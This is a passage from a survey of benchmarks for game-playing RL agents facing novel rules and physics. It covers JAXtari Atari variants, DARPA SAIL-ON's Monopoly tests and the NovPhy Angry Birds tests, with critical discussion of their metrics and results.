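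JAXtari offers two ways to change a game. One is to replace part of the code before the software builds the game. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, researchers replace the function that controls them with one that does nothing and awards no points. They can change gravity, enemy speed or the size of an object in the same way. Another variant turns Kangaroo's coconuts into slightly larger fireballs. These changes become part of the game, so they add almost no computation when it runs.

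The other way is to let the game calculate each step as usual and then alter the result. Researchers can also remove the monkeys this way, by marking them as inactive after every step. This method is closer to HackAtari's, but it changes named values such as "monkey positions" instead of numbered memory cells whose meaning someone first has to work out. It suits changes that leave the game's workings unchanged, such as moving an object, hiding a value or ending the game early. In one Kangaroo variant, touching the bell kills the player.

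Researchers can also combine changes. JAXtari has one change that stops the cars in Freeway and others that set where they start, so an experimenter could keep the cars still and vary only their positions. This could help with a problem in the 2025 study, where the ranking of algorithms depended on where the cars had stopped.

The collection has 25 changes for Kangaroo but none yet for Asterix or River Raid. It also leaves out the cartridges' own modes and difficulty levels, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiments of Rusu and colleagues on it would have to write those variants again.

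### Does the copy match the original?

An emulator runs Atari's own program, but a rewritten game may contain mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues check for them in four stages.

First, a language model writes a specification of the game from the original manual and the Arcade Learning Environment's documentation. The specification covers the available actions, how objects move, how the player scores and when the game ends. Second, another language model compares the specification with the code, looking for rules that are missing from the code and for code that doesn't correspond to any rule. Third, people check these findings and play the original alongside the copy to settle doubtful cases.

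In Frostbite, pressing the fire button reverses the direction of the row of ice under the player's feet and removes one block from the unfinished igloo. In the rewritten code, reversing the ice no longer removed a block once the igloo had all 15. This rule was missing from the specification and looked like a possible error, but a human tester found that the original game works the same way.

In the last stage, the researchers train PPO on both versions and compare the learning curves, which show how the score rises during training. They report similar curves for the 15 games they tested, with final scores of the same order of magnitude. Agents also find the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

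This is much weaker than showing that the two games are identical. Scores of the same order of magnitude can still differ severalfold. Even identical curves could come from games with slightly different collisions or timing, because a curve records only the total score, not how the agent earned it. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that small differences may remain and do not expect agents trained on one version to be able to play the other directly, so for a brittle agent the copy is itself a variant of the original.

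That matters little when researchers train and test an agent entirely within JAXtari, since the base game and the variant share the same code. But it means they cannot take an agent trained on the original and test it on JAXtari's variants, or treat the human scores from the 2025 study as scores on the rewritten games.

JAXtari does not include Atari's copyrighted graphics. People without a licence can use a free set in which every object is a single-colour rectangle. The rules stay the same, but pixel-based agents are so sensitive to appearance that results from the two sets of graphics may not be comparable.

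### Faster training

On one GPU, PPO took an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels and 8 minutes from lists of objects. Each step covers four frames, so it trained on 400 million frames, twice as many as most agents in the 2025 study. Training ran 2,048 copies of a game at once for pixels and 8,192 for objects. Using objects is faster because the software doesn't have to draw the screen.

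JAXtari's rewritten games ran at a million steps a second or more on a GPU. The fastest emulator-based software that Delfosse and colleagues tested reached at most 360,000 steps a second, but it ran on different hardware, two server processors with 128 cores in total.

This speed makes it much easier to train a second agent on every variant, which the 2025 study did not do. With JAXtari, checking whether PPO can learn the Kangaroo variant without monkeys would take about half an hour per agent. Delfosse and colleagues have not yet reported such a check, and all their experiments with variants were zero-shot.

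### Results on 15 games

For those experiments, they trained three PPO agents on the base version of each of 15 games, including Pong, Freeway, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and they then tested it on the ready-made variants without further training. The agents did worse on most variants, sometimes even when the change made the game easier or only replaced the pictures of objects. The paper charts the performance change for each variant but does not list the scores.

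The pattern agrees with the 2025 study, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers judged for themselves that some variants were simplifications, without having people play them. The agents also trained without "sticky actions", a setting used by Rusu and colleagues in which the game randomly repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time. Without it, an agent can rely more on exact timing, which may have made these agents more fragile.

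Delfosse and colleagues also average the size of the change, ignoring its direction. They take the result, which is well above zero, as a sign of consistent collapses. The average can't show this by itself, because a large gain counts the same as a large loss.

Some drops in score are not evidence of shortcuts either. In one variant of the space shooter Phoenix, every shot costs the player 50 points. An agent that has learned to shoot will lose points, because in a zero-shot test it has no chance to learn about the penalty. Delfosse and colleagues themselves warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game behaviour and reward separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants.

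### Giving agents objects instead of pixels

If agents learn shortcuts from the screen, showing them the game differently might prevent this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on four kinds of input. The first was the ordinary screen, and the second was the screen with everything except the objects blacked out. The third used object channels, which are separate black-and-white pictures for each type of object, so the ball appears in one and the opponent's paddle in another. The fourth was a list of numbers giving the objects' positions and other properties.

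All the agents learned to win Pong 21–0. The researchers then tested them against the lazy opponent and against one that was invisible.

| What the agent received | Base game | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Screen with background removed | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Object channels | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of numbers | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

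The list of numbers gave the worst results, even though it included the ball's exact position. Blüml and colleagues think this is because a list loses the spatial arrangement of the game. The networks that take pictures as input process small areas at a time, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle whenever the paddle hits it, which makes it easier to learn that the ball is what matters. Spatial arrangement cannot be the whole explanation, since the agent with the ordinary screen had it too and still lost. The result for object channels against the lazy opponent is also uncertain, with an interval from −1 to 20.

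Object-based pictures protected agents well against changes in colour but much less against changes in how objects behave. The agents' scores still fell sharply when the researchers altered the traffic in Freeway.

Removing distractions from the screen can also remove something the agent needs, and a good score on the base game may not show the loss. In River Raid, removing the background hides the riverbanks, which destroy the player's jet on contact. Agents that could not see the banks still scored about 7,900 on the base game, roughly the same as an agent with the full screen, probably because they had memorised where the banks were. On Linear River, a variant that changes the river, they scored between 2,700 and 2,950, while the agent with the full screen scored 6,689.

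Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that object channels substantially improved zero-shot scores on altered Atari games while keeping scores on the base games competitive. Agents that received both channels and ordinary pixels were more robust than agents with pixels alone, and needed less training. Using both may also avoid the problem in River Raid, since the pixels still show the banks.

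### Training on randomised variants

Researchers can also try to prevent shortcuts by changing the game throughout training, a method called domain randomisation. JAXtari suits this method because it runs thousands of copies of a game at once, and each copy can have its own colours, speeds or ladder positions. If the opponent in Pong is lazy in some copies and moves at random in others, the agent can no longer rely on following its paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this use but do not report trying it. Taiga and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it would help.

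Training on randomly changed copies of a game would only help against shortcuts that the changes disrupt. If the copies of Pong differ only in colour, the opponent's paddle follows the ball in all of them, and an agent can still succeed by watching that paddle.

Randomised training also makes the usual variants unsuitable as tests. If an agent has trained on Freeway with stopped cars, a good score on that variant shows only that it learned one of its training games. Researchers need new variants to test whether it can handle changes it hasn't trained on.

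How much the test variants differ from the training variants also matters. An agent that has trained with cars at half speed and double speed will probably manage a speed in between. A new combination of familiar changes is harder, since Rusu and colleagues found that changes affect one another. A kind of change that was absent from training is harder still, such as moved ladders for an agent that has seen only new colours and speeds. Researchers should set the test variants aside before training begins. If they keep adjusting the training until the agent does well on these variants, the variants no longer test how it handles unfamiliar games.

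## Monopoly with changed house rules

When the same researchers build an agent and choose its test, they may prepare the agent for the changes they have in mind, even without meaning to. DARPA tried to prevent this in a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 and was named after its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019). Monopoly was one of the programme's test games. People already play it with many house rules, and Peng and colleagues note that it is easy to modify without breaking it.

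SAIL-ON also required faster adaptation than the Atari studies. A fine-tuned Atari agent practices a variant for millions of steps, but a Monopoly agent in SAIL-ON had to adjust during a single series of games, without stopping to retrain.

### Separate teams for agents and tests

DARPA defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". A programmer who writes a Monopoly agent for exactly two dice makes an explicit assumption, and also makes an implicit one if they never consider that a die might be loaded. An unlucky run of rolls is not a novelty, because the ordinary game allows for it.

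Under this definition, a wealth tax at Go can be novel to one agent and familiar to another. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that researchers could then compare two agents on the same novelty only if both had identical experience. They instead define a novelty as a difference between two versions of a game, regardless of who is playing. This makes tests easier to repeat, but the difference may not surprise a particular agent, especially one whose designers knew about it.

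SAIL-ON therefore controlled who knew about the changes. Mayank Kejriwal, whose group at the University of Southern California (USC) built the Monopoly test, wrote in The Conversation that a team could develop either agents or test environments, but not both. The call for proposals, however, allowed an organisation to bid for both if it submitted separate proposals and explained how its own agent would gain no advantage.

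DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to build tests, with a "firewall" between the two groups, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an overview co-written by the programme's manager, Ted Senator. Agent designers who know that property prices will rise can train their agent on higher prices or write a rule for them. A good score would then reflect that preparation rather than the agent's ability to cope with surprises.

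DARPA also tested each agent in several settings to discourage teams from specialising in one game. Besides Monopoly, these included Angry Birds, Minecraft, a pole-balancing task, a shooting game and image recognition.

The separation was not complete. Kejriwal and Thomas published example changes for teams to practise on and occasionally released some of the changes they had used in evaluations, so teams knew roughly what kinds of change to expect. The evaluators also relied on good faith, since an agent could in principle detect a change from a quirk of the software instead of from events in the game.

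### Eight kinds of change

The SAIL-ON teams sorted novelties into eight levels. The table gives the chess examples from Holder and colleagues alongside Monopoly examples. The Monopoly examples for agents, goals and events are hypothetical.

| Level | Monopoly example | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Players can put up a new kind of building, besides houses and hotels | The board has more columns |
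| 2. Agents | An opponent refuses every trade | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| 3. Actions | A player may choose to stay in jail, for a fee each time they collect rent | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| 4. Relations | A player who builds on one property must build on the whole colour group in the same move | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| 5. Interactions | Players may lend each other money | A player who captures a piece also loses one |
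| 6. Rules or environment | The British board replaces the American one | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| 7. Goals | An opponent cares only about bankrupting one rival | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| 8. Events | A fire destroys a hotel every tenth round | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Published lists differ on the sixth level. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) both call it "rules", and the second defines it as covering global constraints on everything in the game. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a list from January 2022 that calls it "environments" and gives wind and darkness as examples. Holder and colleagues also use "environment" in the version they describe as final.

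Despite its name, level 6 does not include every change that a Monopoly player would call a rule change. Lending money and building on a whole colour group at once would both need new rules, but they belong to other levels. An agent's results on level 6 therefore do not measure how well it copes with new rules in general.

The boundaries are unclear elsewhere too. Kejriwal and Thomas list an extra die as an example of a new class, but describe it as a new entity from an existing class. Molineaux and colleagues define object novelty in a way that excludes further objects of a familiar type. The level for goals covers the aims of other players, yet the chess example changes what both players must do to win. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that groups applied the definitions differently, and propose formal replacements. They also say that the levels do not form a real hierarchy, despite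 the name, so a level 8 change need not be harder than a level 1 change.

### What the simulator can alter

Kejriwal's group called its simulator GNOME, short for Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) reports that the group worked with Purdue University and had an initial $1.2 million from DARPA. Kejriwal and Thomas's paper appeared in 2025 but describes the version of GNOME that existed soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. That version could make hundreds of changes to the dice, the prices and rents, the colours of properties, and the order and size of the squares.

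Some of these changes have less obvious effects on strategy. Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so a player rolling three dice can never move from Park Place to Boardwalk in a single roll. Three dice also raise the average move from seven squares to 10.5, so a player collects the $200 at Go about every four turns instead of every six, ignoring jail and cards. Income from Go therefore rises by half, but the chance of having to pay rent on a given roll stays about the same because the player still lands on one square per roll.

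Another change stretches a square over several spaces, and the best response depends on which square is stretched. If each of the two tax squares takes up five spaces, a player may pay tax several times in one lap and should keep more cash in hand. If an ordinary property takes up five spaces, opponents will land on it more often, so it is worth paying much more for.

A third change turns every property green except for one colour group. Kejriwal and Thomas tried this with Boardwalk and Park Place as the exception, and found that the game might never end. If different players owned the two properties, each usually tried to buy the other's and refused to sell their own. Nobody could build on them, and everyone kept collecting $200 at Go. None of the four programs in the demonstration could adapt its strategy to break the deadlock.

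For the evaluations, the USC group kept a separate, secret library of 45 to 50 changes. DARPA had said it preferred unpredictable generators to ones that choose from a list of prepared situations. GNOME mostly chose from a list, although it could vary a change from game to game, for example by setting the number of dice to three, four or five.

Kejriwal and Thomas were still working on new ways for players to interact, including collusion, and on replacing the American board with the British one. They also planned to study changes to the game's basic rules, hoping to learn which features of Monopoly are fundamental and which are easy to alter. They expected agents to adapt more easily to changes in one kind of feature than in the other.

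### A series of 100 games

In the SAIL-ON evaluations, a trial was 100 games of Monopoly against three opponents whose strategies the evaluators had written in advance. The evaluators introduced one change at an undisclosed point, which varied between trials, and kept it for the remaining games. The agent had to signal when it believed the game had changed.

Four equally good players would each win 25% of their games, so 25% is the natural baseline for a win rate. An agent's win rate depends as much on the opponents as on the agent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76% of standard games against the three prepared opponents, but when the evaluators put two copies of it at the same table, the copies won about 41% and 39%.

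The three opponents also never adapted to the new rules, so a change that ruins their strategies will raise the agent's win rate even if the agent plays as before.

### An agent that looks one move ahead

Two of the first three teams that USC evaluated did not use RL. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent uses planning instead. It assigns a value to the position that each possible move would produce, rules out moves that could leave it bankrupt, and picks the remaining move with the highest value. It looks only one move ahead because the dice, the cards and the other players' choices lead to too many possible futures.

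The value of a position *s* is a sum of four terms:

*V*(*s*) = *M*<sub>assets</sub> + *R*<sub>s</sub> + *R*<sub>l</sub> + *M*<sub>monopoly</sub>

The first term is the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties. The second is the rent it expects to receive over the next five turns, minus the rent it expects to pay. The third is a similar estimate for the next five trips round the board. The fourth is the benefit of completing a colour group. To calculate it, the agent estimates the rent from a completed and developed group, then halves that figure for each property it still lacks, so if it owns one property out of three, it divides the rent by four. It does this for each colour it holds and uses the highest result.

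This design can cope with some changes without any training. Suppose Boardwalk turns lime green and is the only property of that colour. An agent that owns it owns the whole colour group, so it counts the full rent and has a strong reason to build. It only has to read the new colour from the board. The agent stores prices, rents and the odds of each dice roll as separate numbers, which it can update during play. An RL agent's neural network has no such list of prices to correct, so the agent usually needs more training.

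Some changes do not appear on the board, and the agent has to infer them from what happens. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, gives an example from a later version. A player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally $50. The agent expects the player to have $450 left but sees $477. It then tries every fine from $1 to $500 in its model of the game, and only $23 fits. From then on, it plans with a fine of $23.

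### Results of the 2021 evaluation

The results Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published in 2021 use three earlier categories: class novelty (CN), such as a new type of property or action; attribute novelty (AN), such as a different rent or mortgage rate; and representation novelty (RN), such as a new order of properties on the board. The eight levels later incorporated these categories, so each level covers new classes, attributes or representations of something.

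The evaluators graded the changes in each category as easy, medium or hard. Detection is the share of trials in which an agent correctly reported the change without having raised a false alarm before it.

| Changes | Agent: detection | Best competitor: detection | Agent: games won | Best competitor: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
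| CN, medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN, hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN, medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN, easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN, medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| RN, hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent won more games than its best competitor in every row of the results except hard class novelties. In every category, it was at least as good at detecting changes, although both agents usually missed changes to the board's layout.

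The detection rates are less certain than the win rates. In *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2022) report average win rates for the three categories that match this table exactly. Their detection rates are lower, at 31% for class novelties (the table's average is 45%), 72% for attributes (85%) and 23% for representations (39%). They do not explain the difference.

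The agent misses some rule changes because it never experiments just to look for them. It can discover a ban on building in one colour only if it completes that colour group and tries to build. It can discover a new resale price for hotels only if it sells one, which it rarely does because a player with hotels is usually winning. These misses may do little harm to its play, since a rule about selling hotels hardly matters to a player who keeps them.

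The difficulty grades predict the agent's results poorly. The agent won more games under hard representation novelties than under easy ones, did far better under medium attribute novelties than under easy ones, and detected hard class novelties slightly more often than easy ones.

### Adaptation or better odds?

The agent won 76% of standard games, 94% under medium attribute novelties and 29% under hard class novelties. A change can make the game easier or harder to win for a player who does nothing differently, so these win rates alone don't measure how well the agent adapted. Cheaper properties, for example, might help an agent that buys cautiously and hurt opponents that had relied on bankrupting it.

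The best competitor's results help separate the two effects. Under medium attribute novelties, its win rate also rose, from 64% to 69%. The changes may have made the prepared opponents easier to beat, but the agent gained 18 points and the competitor only five, so easier opponents probably don't fully explain the agent's gain. Under hard class novelties, the competitor's win rate fell to 43%. These changes probably hurt most agents, but the competitor's score shows that it was possible to win more than 29% of games. The comparison is rough because the best competitor may have been a different team in different rows.

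The programme's main measure of how well an agent reacted does not solve this problem, because it divides the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline program's win rate before it. A strong Monopoly player can therefore score above 100% without adapting at all.

A better comparison is between two copies of one agent on the same variant, with one copy unable to adapt. Thai and colleagues made this comparison in a 2023 study. After changes to actions, their agent won 83% of games with its novelty-handling software on and 76% with it off. The win rates were 82% and 68% after changes to relations, and 90% and 73% after changes to interactions. Both copies faced the same altered odds, so the gains of 7 to 17 points are much better evidence of adaptation than a raw win rate. But the researchers chose these changes themselves, so the experiment lacks the protection that SAIL-ON's separate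 teams were meant to provide.

The same study includes an external evaluation in which neither side knew the other's methods. The evaluators used more than 60 changes and at least 600 trials. The agent detected every change to actions and interactions and 80% of the hardest changes to relations, with no false alarms. These results are much better than those from 2021, though the kinds of change were different.

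Its effect on winning is harder to judge. The agent's win rates after the changes, converted from the programme's ratio, ranged from 74% to 99% across the nine combinations of category and difficulty. Before the changes, they ranged from 79% to 98%, although the agent was playing standard Monopoly in every case. Thai and colleagues do not explain this variation, so a difference of a few points before and after a change is not good evidence that the change had any effect. The external evaluation also did not include a copy of the agent with its novelty handling switched off, which would have made the results much easier to interpret.

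### How the programme ended

SAIL-ON finished in 2023 after three major evaluations. By then, each agent had to handle all eight kinds of change in three settings and a military simulation. In the last phase, it also had to report which kind of change had occurred.

Holder and colleagues conclude that good performance after a change does not directly depend on detecting it. Some agents could not adapt but kept playing well because their methods did not rely on what had changed. Looking for changes also takes time and effort that an agent could spend on playing. In Monopoly, an agent that sold a hotel to check its resale price would lose the hotel's rent.

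Identifying the kind of change did not help agents much either. The programme asked them to classify changes by the eight levels, and a label such as "relation" is much less useful for deciding what to do next than knowing that the jail fine is now $23.

Other participants want agents to do more than recover. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that it gets better at handling disruptions as it experiences them, as the immune system does. To test this, researchers would need to introduce several changes in turn and see whether the agent recovers faster from the later ones.

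Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change will be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. They still consider it essential to hide the changes from the agents' designers, but acknowledge that this makes the results hard for other researchers to check. Hiding the changes also makes it hard to learn from failures. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not work out why hard class novelties cut their agent's win rate to 29%, because they did not know what the changes were.

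## Angry Birds with changed physics and agents

Changes to physics in Angry Birds, another of SAIL-ON's test games, are harder to identify than a new jail fine in Monopoly, which an agent can work out from a single payment. A shot that falls short could be caused by stronger gravity, a heavier bird or a weaker slingshot, and the agent sees only where the bird went.

*Science Birds Novelty* describes a test version of Angry Birds that Xue, Pinto and colleagues built at the Australian National University from an open-source copy of the game. The player has a fixed number of birds and passes a level by destroying all the pigs, which usually shelter behind blocks. For each shot, an agent chooses how to pull the bird back in the slingshot and, with some birds, when to trigger a special power. It can request a screenshot or a list of the objects with their outlines and colours. With the list, the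 agent doesn't have to recognise objects itself, so a failure is more likely to come from poor reasoning about physics.

### A competition with secret changes

AIBIRDS is a contest for programs that play Angry Birds, held almost every year since 2012. In 2021, the organisers added a novelty track with six changes that they kept secret from the entrants. One was an egg-shaped object that deducted 10,000 points when hit, and another was a bird that slid along the ground. The others were red pigs, a stronger launch for red birds, a game turned upside down and swapped colour channels.

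Each trial began with up to ten levels of the base game ("normal" levels) and continued with 40 changed ("novel") ones. Agents had one attempt at each level and reported after each whether they believed the game had changed. They scored points only on levels they passed.

| Agent | Trials correctly detected | Novel levels needed to detect | Points on novel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 million |
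| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 million |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 million |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 million |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 million |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 million |

As in Monopoly, the agents that were best at detecting changes did not play best afterwards. OpenMIND won the detection prize, which was based on both accuracy and speed, but came fifth on points. BamBirds, which won the standard contest in 2019, almost never reported a change correctly but scored more points than OpenMIND.

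Like win rates in Monopoly, the points favour agents that were strong before the change. An agent can also sometimes ignore the change without losing points, for example if its shots happen to miss the egg.

### Eight novelties in five kinds of level

NovPhy uses the same software. Gamage and colleagues designed it so that an agent could not ignore the change, and they made one novelty for each of SAIL-ON's eight levels.

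| SAIL-ON level | Novelty in NovPhy |
|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | A fan blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | An air current that pushes objects up becomes stronger |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic, repelling each other and attracting other objects |
| Relations | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| Environments | Gravity pulls upwards |
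| Goals | The air current pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | A storm begins when the first bird dies and pushes moving objects to the right |

The air current is part of the base game. Gamage and colleagues treat it as an agent with its own goal, so they count its reversal as a change of goal. For the player, the reversal changes only the physics, and the aim is still to destroy the pigs. A score on this novelty is therefore weak evidence of how well a game-playing agent would cope with a new objective.

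Each novelty appears in five kinds of level, called physical scenarios. In the first, the player destroys the target with a single force, and in the second, with several. In the other three, the player has to roll a round object into the target, make something fall on it, or slide an object into it.

The eight novelties and five scenarios form 40 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers designed one template by hand for the novel levels and another for the matching normal levels. A generator produces as many levels as needed from each template by moving the objects and adding irrelevant ones as distractions. To keep the intended solution possible, it checks constraints that the designers set, such as which objects a bird must be able to reach.

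The crossed design helps separate two reasons for failure. An agent that fails with the fan in all five scenarios probably can't handle the fan, while one that fails at rolling under all eight novelties probably has trouble with rolling itself. Testing the fan only in rolling levels would not distinguish these reasons. The separation is imperfect because each pairing has only one novel template, which may be unusually hard.

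### No way round, and no old solution

NovPhy's first design rule is that every solution to a novel level must involve the effect of the novelty. Gamage and colleagues explain this with bowling. If the lane becomes slippery, the player must roll the ball over it to knock down the pins, but a slippery patch beside the lane would test nothing. To apply the rule, they divide a solution into the shot's immediate impact, the motion that follows and the final contact with the target, and require the novelty to affect at least one of these.

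Their second rule is that the solution must differ between the normal level and the novel one. The first rule does not ensure this. A slight change in gravity, for example, affects every shot, but the usual shot might still hit the pig. An agent that passed such a level might not have adapted.

The level that pairs rolling with the storm shows how the rules work together. In the normal version, the player hits a round object and it rolls into the pig. In the novel version, the object reaches the pig only if the storm pushes it. The player has two birds, and the storm begins only when the first one dies, so the player has to waste the first bird and hit the object with the second. An agent that opens with its usual shot may knock the object out of position before the storm begins.

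Gamage and colleagues created each normal level by removing the novelty and then adjusting the level so that it could be solved without it. The normal and novel levels can therefore differ in layout as well as in the novelty, and some of an agent's difficulty may come from the layout. The Atari and Monopoly variants mostly avoid this problem. Testing the agent on the novel layout without the novelty would control for layout, but that level may have no solution.

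The second rule also makes detection trivial in principle. In practice, the solution changes more in some levels than in others. When the upward air current became stronger in single-force levels, players only had to adjust their aim slightly, and some people solved these levels without realising anything had changed.

### Four measures

NovPhy uses two measures of detection and two of adaptation. Let *T* be the set of all trials and *C* the set of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change, meaning that it raises no alarm during the normal levels and at least one during the novel levels. |*T*| and |*C*| are the numbers of trials in these sets.

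The share of correctly detected trials (CDT) is:

CDT = |*C*| / |*T*|

Detection delay (DD) is the average number of novel levels the agent plays before reporting the change, including the level on which it does so. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is that number in trial *t*, then:

DD = (sum of *d*<sub>t</sub> over the trials in *C*) / |*C*|

For adaptation, let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of trials in which the agent passes the *i*th novel level, and *n* the number of novel levels in a trial. Asymptotic performance (AP) is the average pass rate over the last *m* novel levels. The area under the success curve (AUS) is the average over all of them:

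AP = (*p*<sub>n−m+1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *m*

AUS = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

Suppose an agent plays four trials, each with six novel levels, and *m* is three.

| Trial | First alarm | Results on the six novel levels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Second novel level | fail, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass |
| B | Fourth novel level | fail, fail, fail, fail, pass, pass |
| C | During the normal levels | fail, pass, pass, pass, pass, pass |
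| D | None | fail, fail, fail, fail, fail, pass |

Only A and B count as correctly detected, so CDT is 2/4, or 0.5. Detection delay is (2 + 4)/2, or 3 levels. The agent passed 9 of the 12 levels counted for AP (the last three of each trial), so AP is 0.75. It passed 12 of the 24 novel levels overall, so AUS is 0.5.

Trial C contains the agent's best play but counts as a detection failure because of the false alarm. Trial D is left out of the average delay because the agent never noticed the change. An agent that detects only the most obvious changes can therefore have a very short average delay.

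When *m* is half of *n*, as here, the pass rate on the first half of the novel levels is 2 × AUS − AP. In the example, the agent's pass rate rose from 25% in the first half to 75% in the second. If AP and AUS are equal, the pass rate was the same in both halves.

Gamage and colleagues calculate all four measures for each pairing, then average the results for each novelty across its five scenarios and for each scenario across the eight novelties.

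### How well did agents detect the changes?

In the 2023 study, 11 agents played 40 trials of every pairing. Each trial had 1 to 40 normal levels, followed by 40 novel ones. The learning agents had trained on normal levels from the same template, and every agent returned to its initial state after each trial.

Four agents took the uninformed test, in which they had to detect the change themselves. Datalab and Eagle's Wing, both former AIBIRDS winners, choose among several hand-written strategies, such as shooting at round objects. Pig Shooter only aims directly at pigs, and the fourth agent shoots at random.

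The 47 human players were adults with little or no experience of Angry Birds. Each played ten trials. Each trial had one to four normal levels and four novel ones, and after every level the players said whether they had noticed a novelty. They correctly detected 96% of the changes, usually on the first novel level. They were slightly slower to notice changes they couldn't see before shooting, such as magnetic blocks.

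Datalab and Eagle's Wing each detected about 45% of the changes, after eight to ten novel levels on average. Pig Shooter detected only 15%, but was the fastest of the four agents when it did, taking about five levels. Its single strategy tended to produce the same result before and after a change, which left few differences to detect.

The detectors were simple and raised an alarm when an agent's recent pass rate moved far enough from its earlier or expected rate. Gamage and colleagues tried several settings for each agent and reported results from the one that detected the most changes, so the figures probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat.

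Even so, an agent could have beaten all four on CDT by raising one alarm at a random point in each trial. If the number of normal levels is equally likely to be anything from one to 40, about 69% of those alarms would fall among the novel levels and count as correct. The average delay would be about 20 levels, which would show that the agent was guessing, so neither detection measure is reliable without the other.

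### How well did they recover?

The other seven agents took the informed test, in which the researchers told them when the novelty appeared. Six of them were versions of two neural networks, three of each. One network was a DQN, the type used in the Atari studies, which estimates the value of each action. The other, called Relational, added a component for relating objects to one another. The offline version of each network stopped learning before the test, the online version kept retraining on the novel levels, and the "Adapt" version used a method called NAPPING.

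The seventh agent, Naive Adapt, begins by shooting at pigs. After a change, it tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works, then repeats that combination until it fails.

The table gives asymptotic performance, averaged over the five scenarios. This is performance on the last 20 of 40 novel levels for agents and the last two of four for people.

| Novelty | People | DQN offline | DQN online | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt | Naive Adapt | Datalab |
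|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Fan | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Stronger air current | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Magnetic blocks | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Slingshot on the right | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inverted gravity | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
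| Reversed air current | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Storm | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Averaged over all eight novelties, people passed 84% of their last levels. DQN passed 15% offline and 19% with ordinary retraining, both close to the 18% that Naive Adapt achieved without a neural network. NAPPING raised DQN's result to 44% and did the same for Relational.

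The agents failed almost every level with inverted gravity or a moved slingshot, although these changes were among the easiest for people. This was mostly because of a trajectory planner supplied with the test, which calculates how to release the bird to hit a given target but assumes normal conditions. The learning agents chose the target and left the calculation to the planner, which was wrong once gravity pointed upwards. Learning to choose better targets would not have solved this. The random agent, which picked its own release points, passed 3% of the inverted-gravity levels, more than any of the ten other agents. These near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents' ability to learn.

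People had the most trouble with changes that required precise shots, such as the magnetic blocks. The magnetic blocks were the only novelty on which any agent's average was higher than people's, but the agents had practised on at least 20 novel levels before the scores in the table began, and people did better when the two were compared over the same number of levels.

AUS shows how quickly each group recovered. On the fan levels, people improved about as much over four novel levels as DQN Adapt did over 40. People's AUS was 0.73, which means they passed about 61% of their first two levels and 85% of their last two. DQN Adapt's AUS was 0.62, so it passed about 51% of its first 20 levels and 73% of its last 20.

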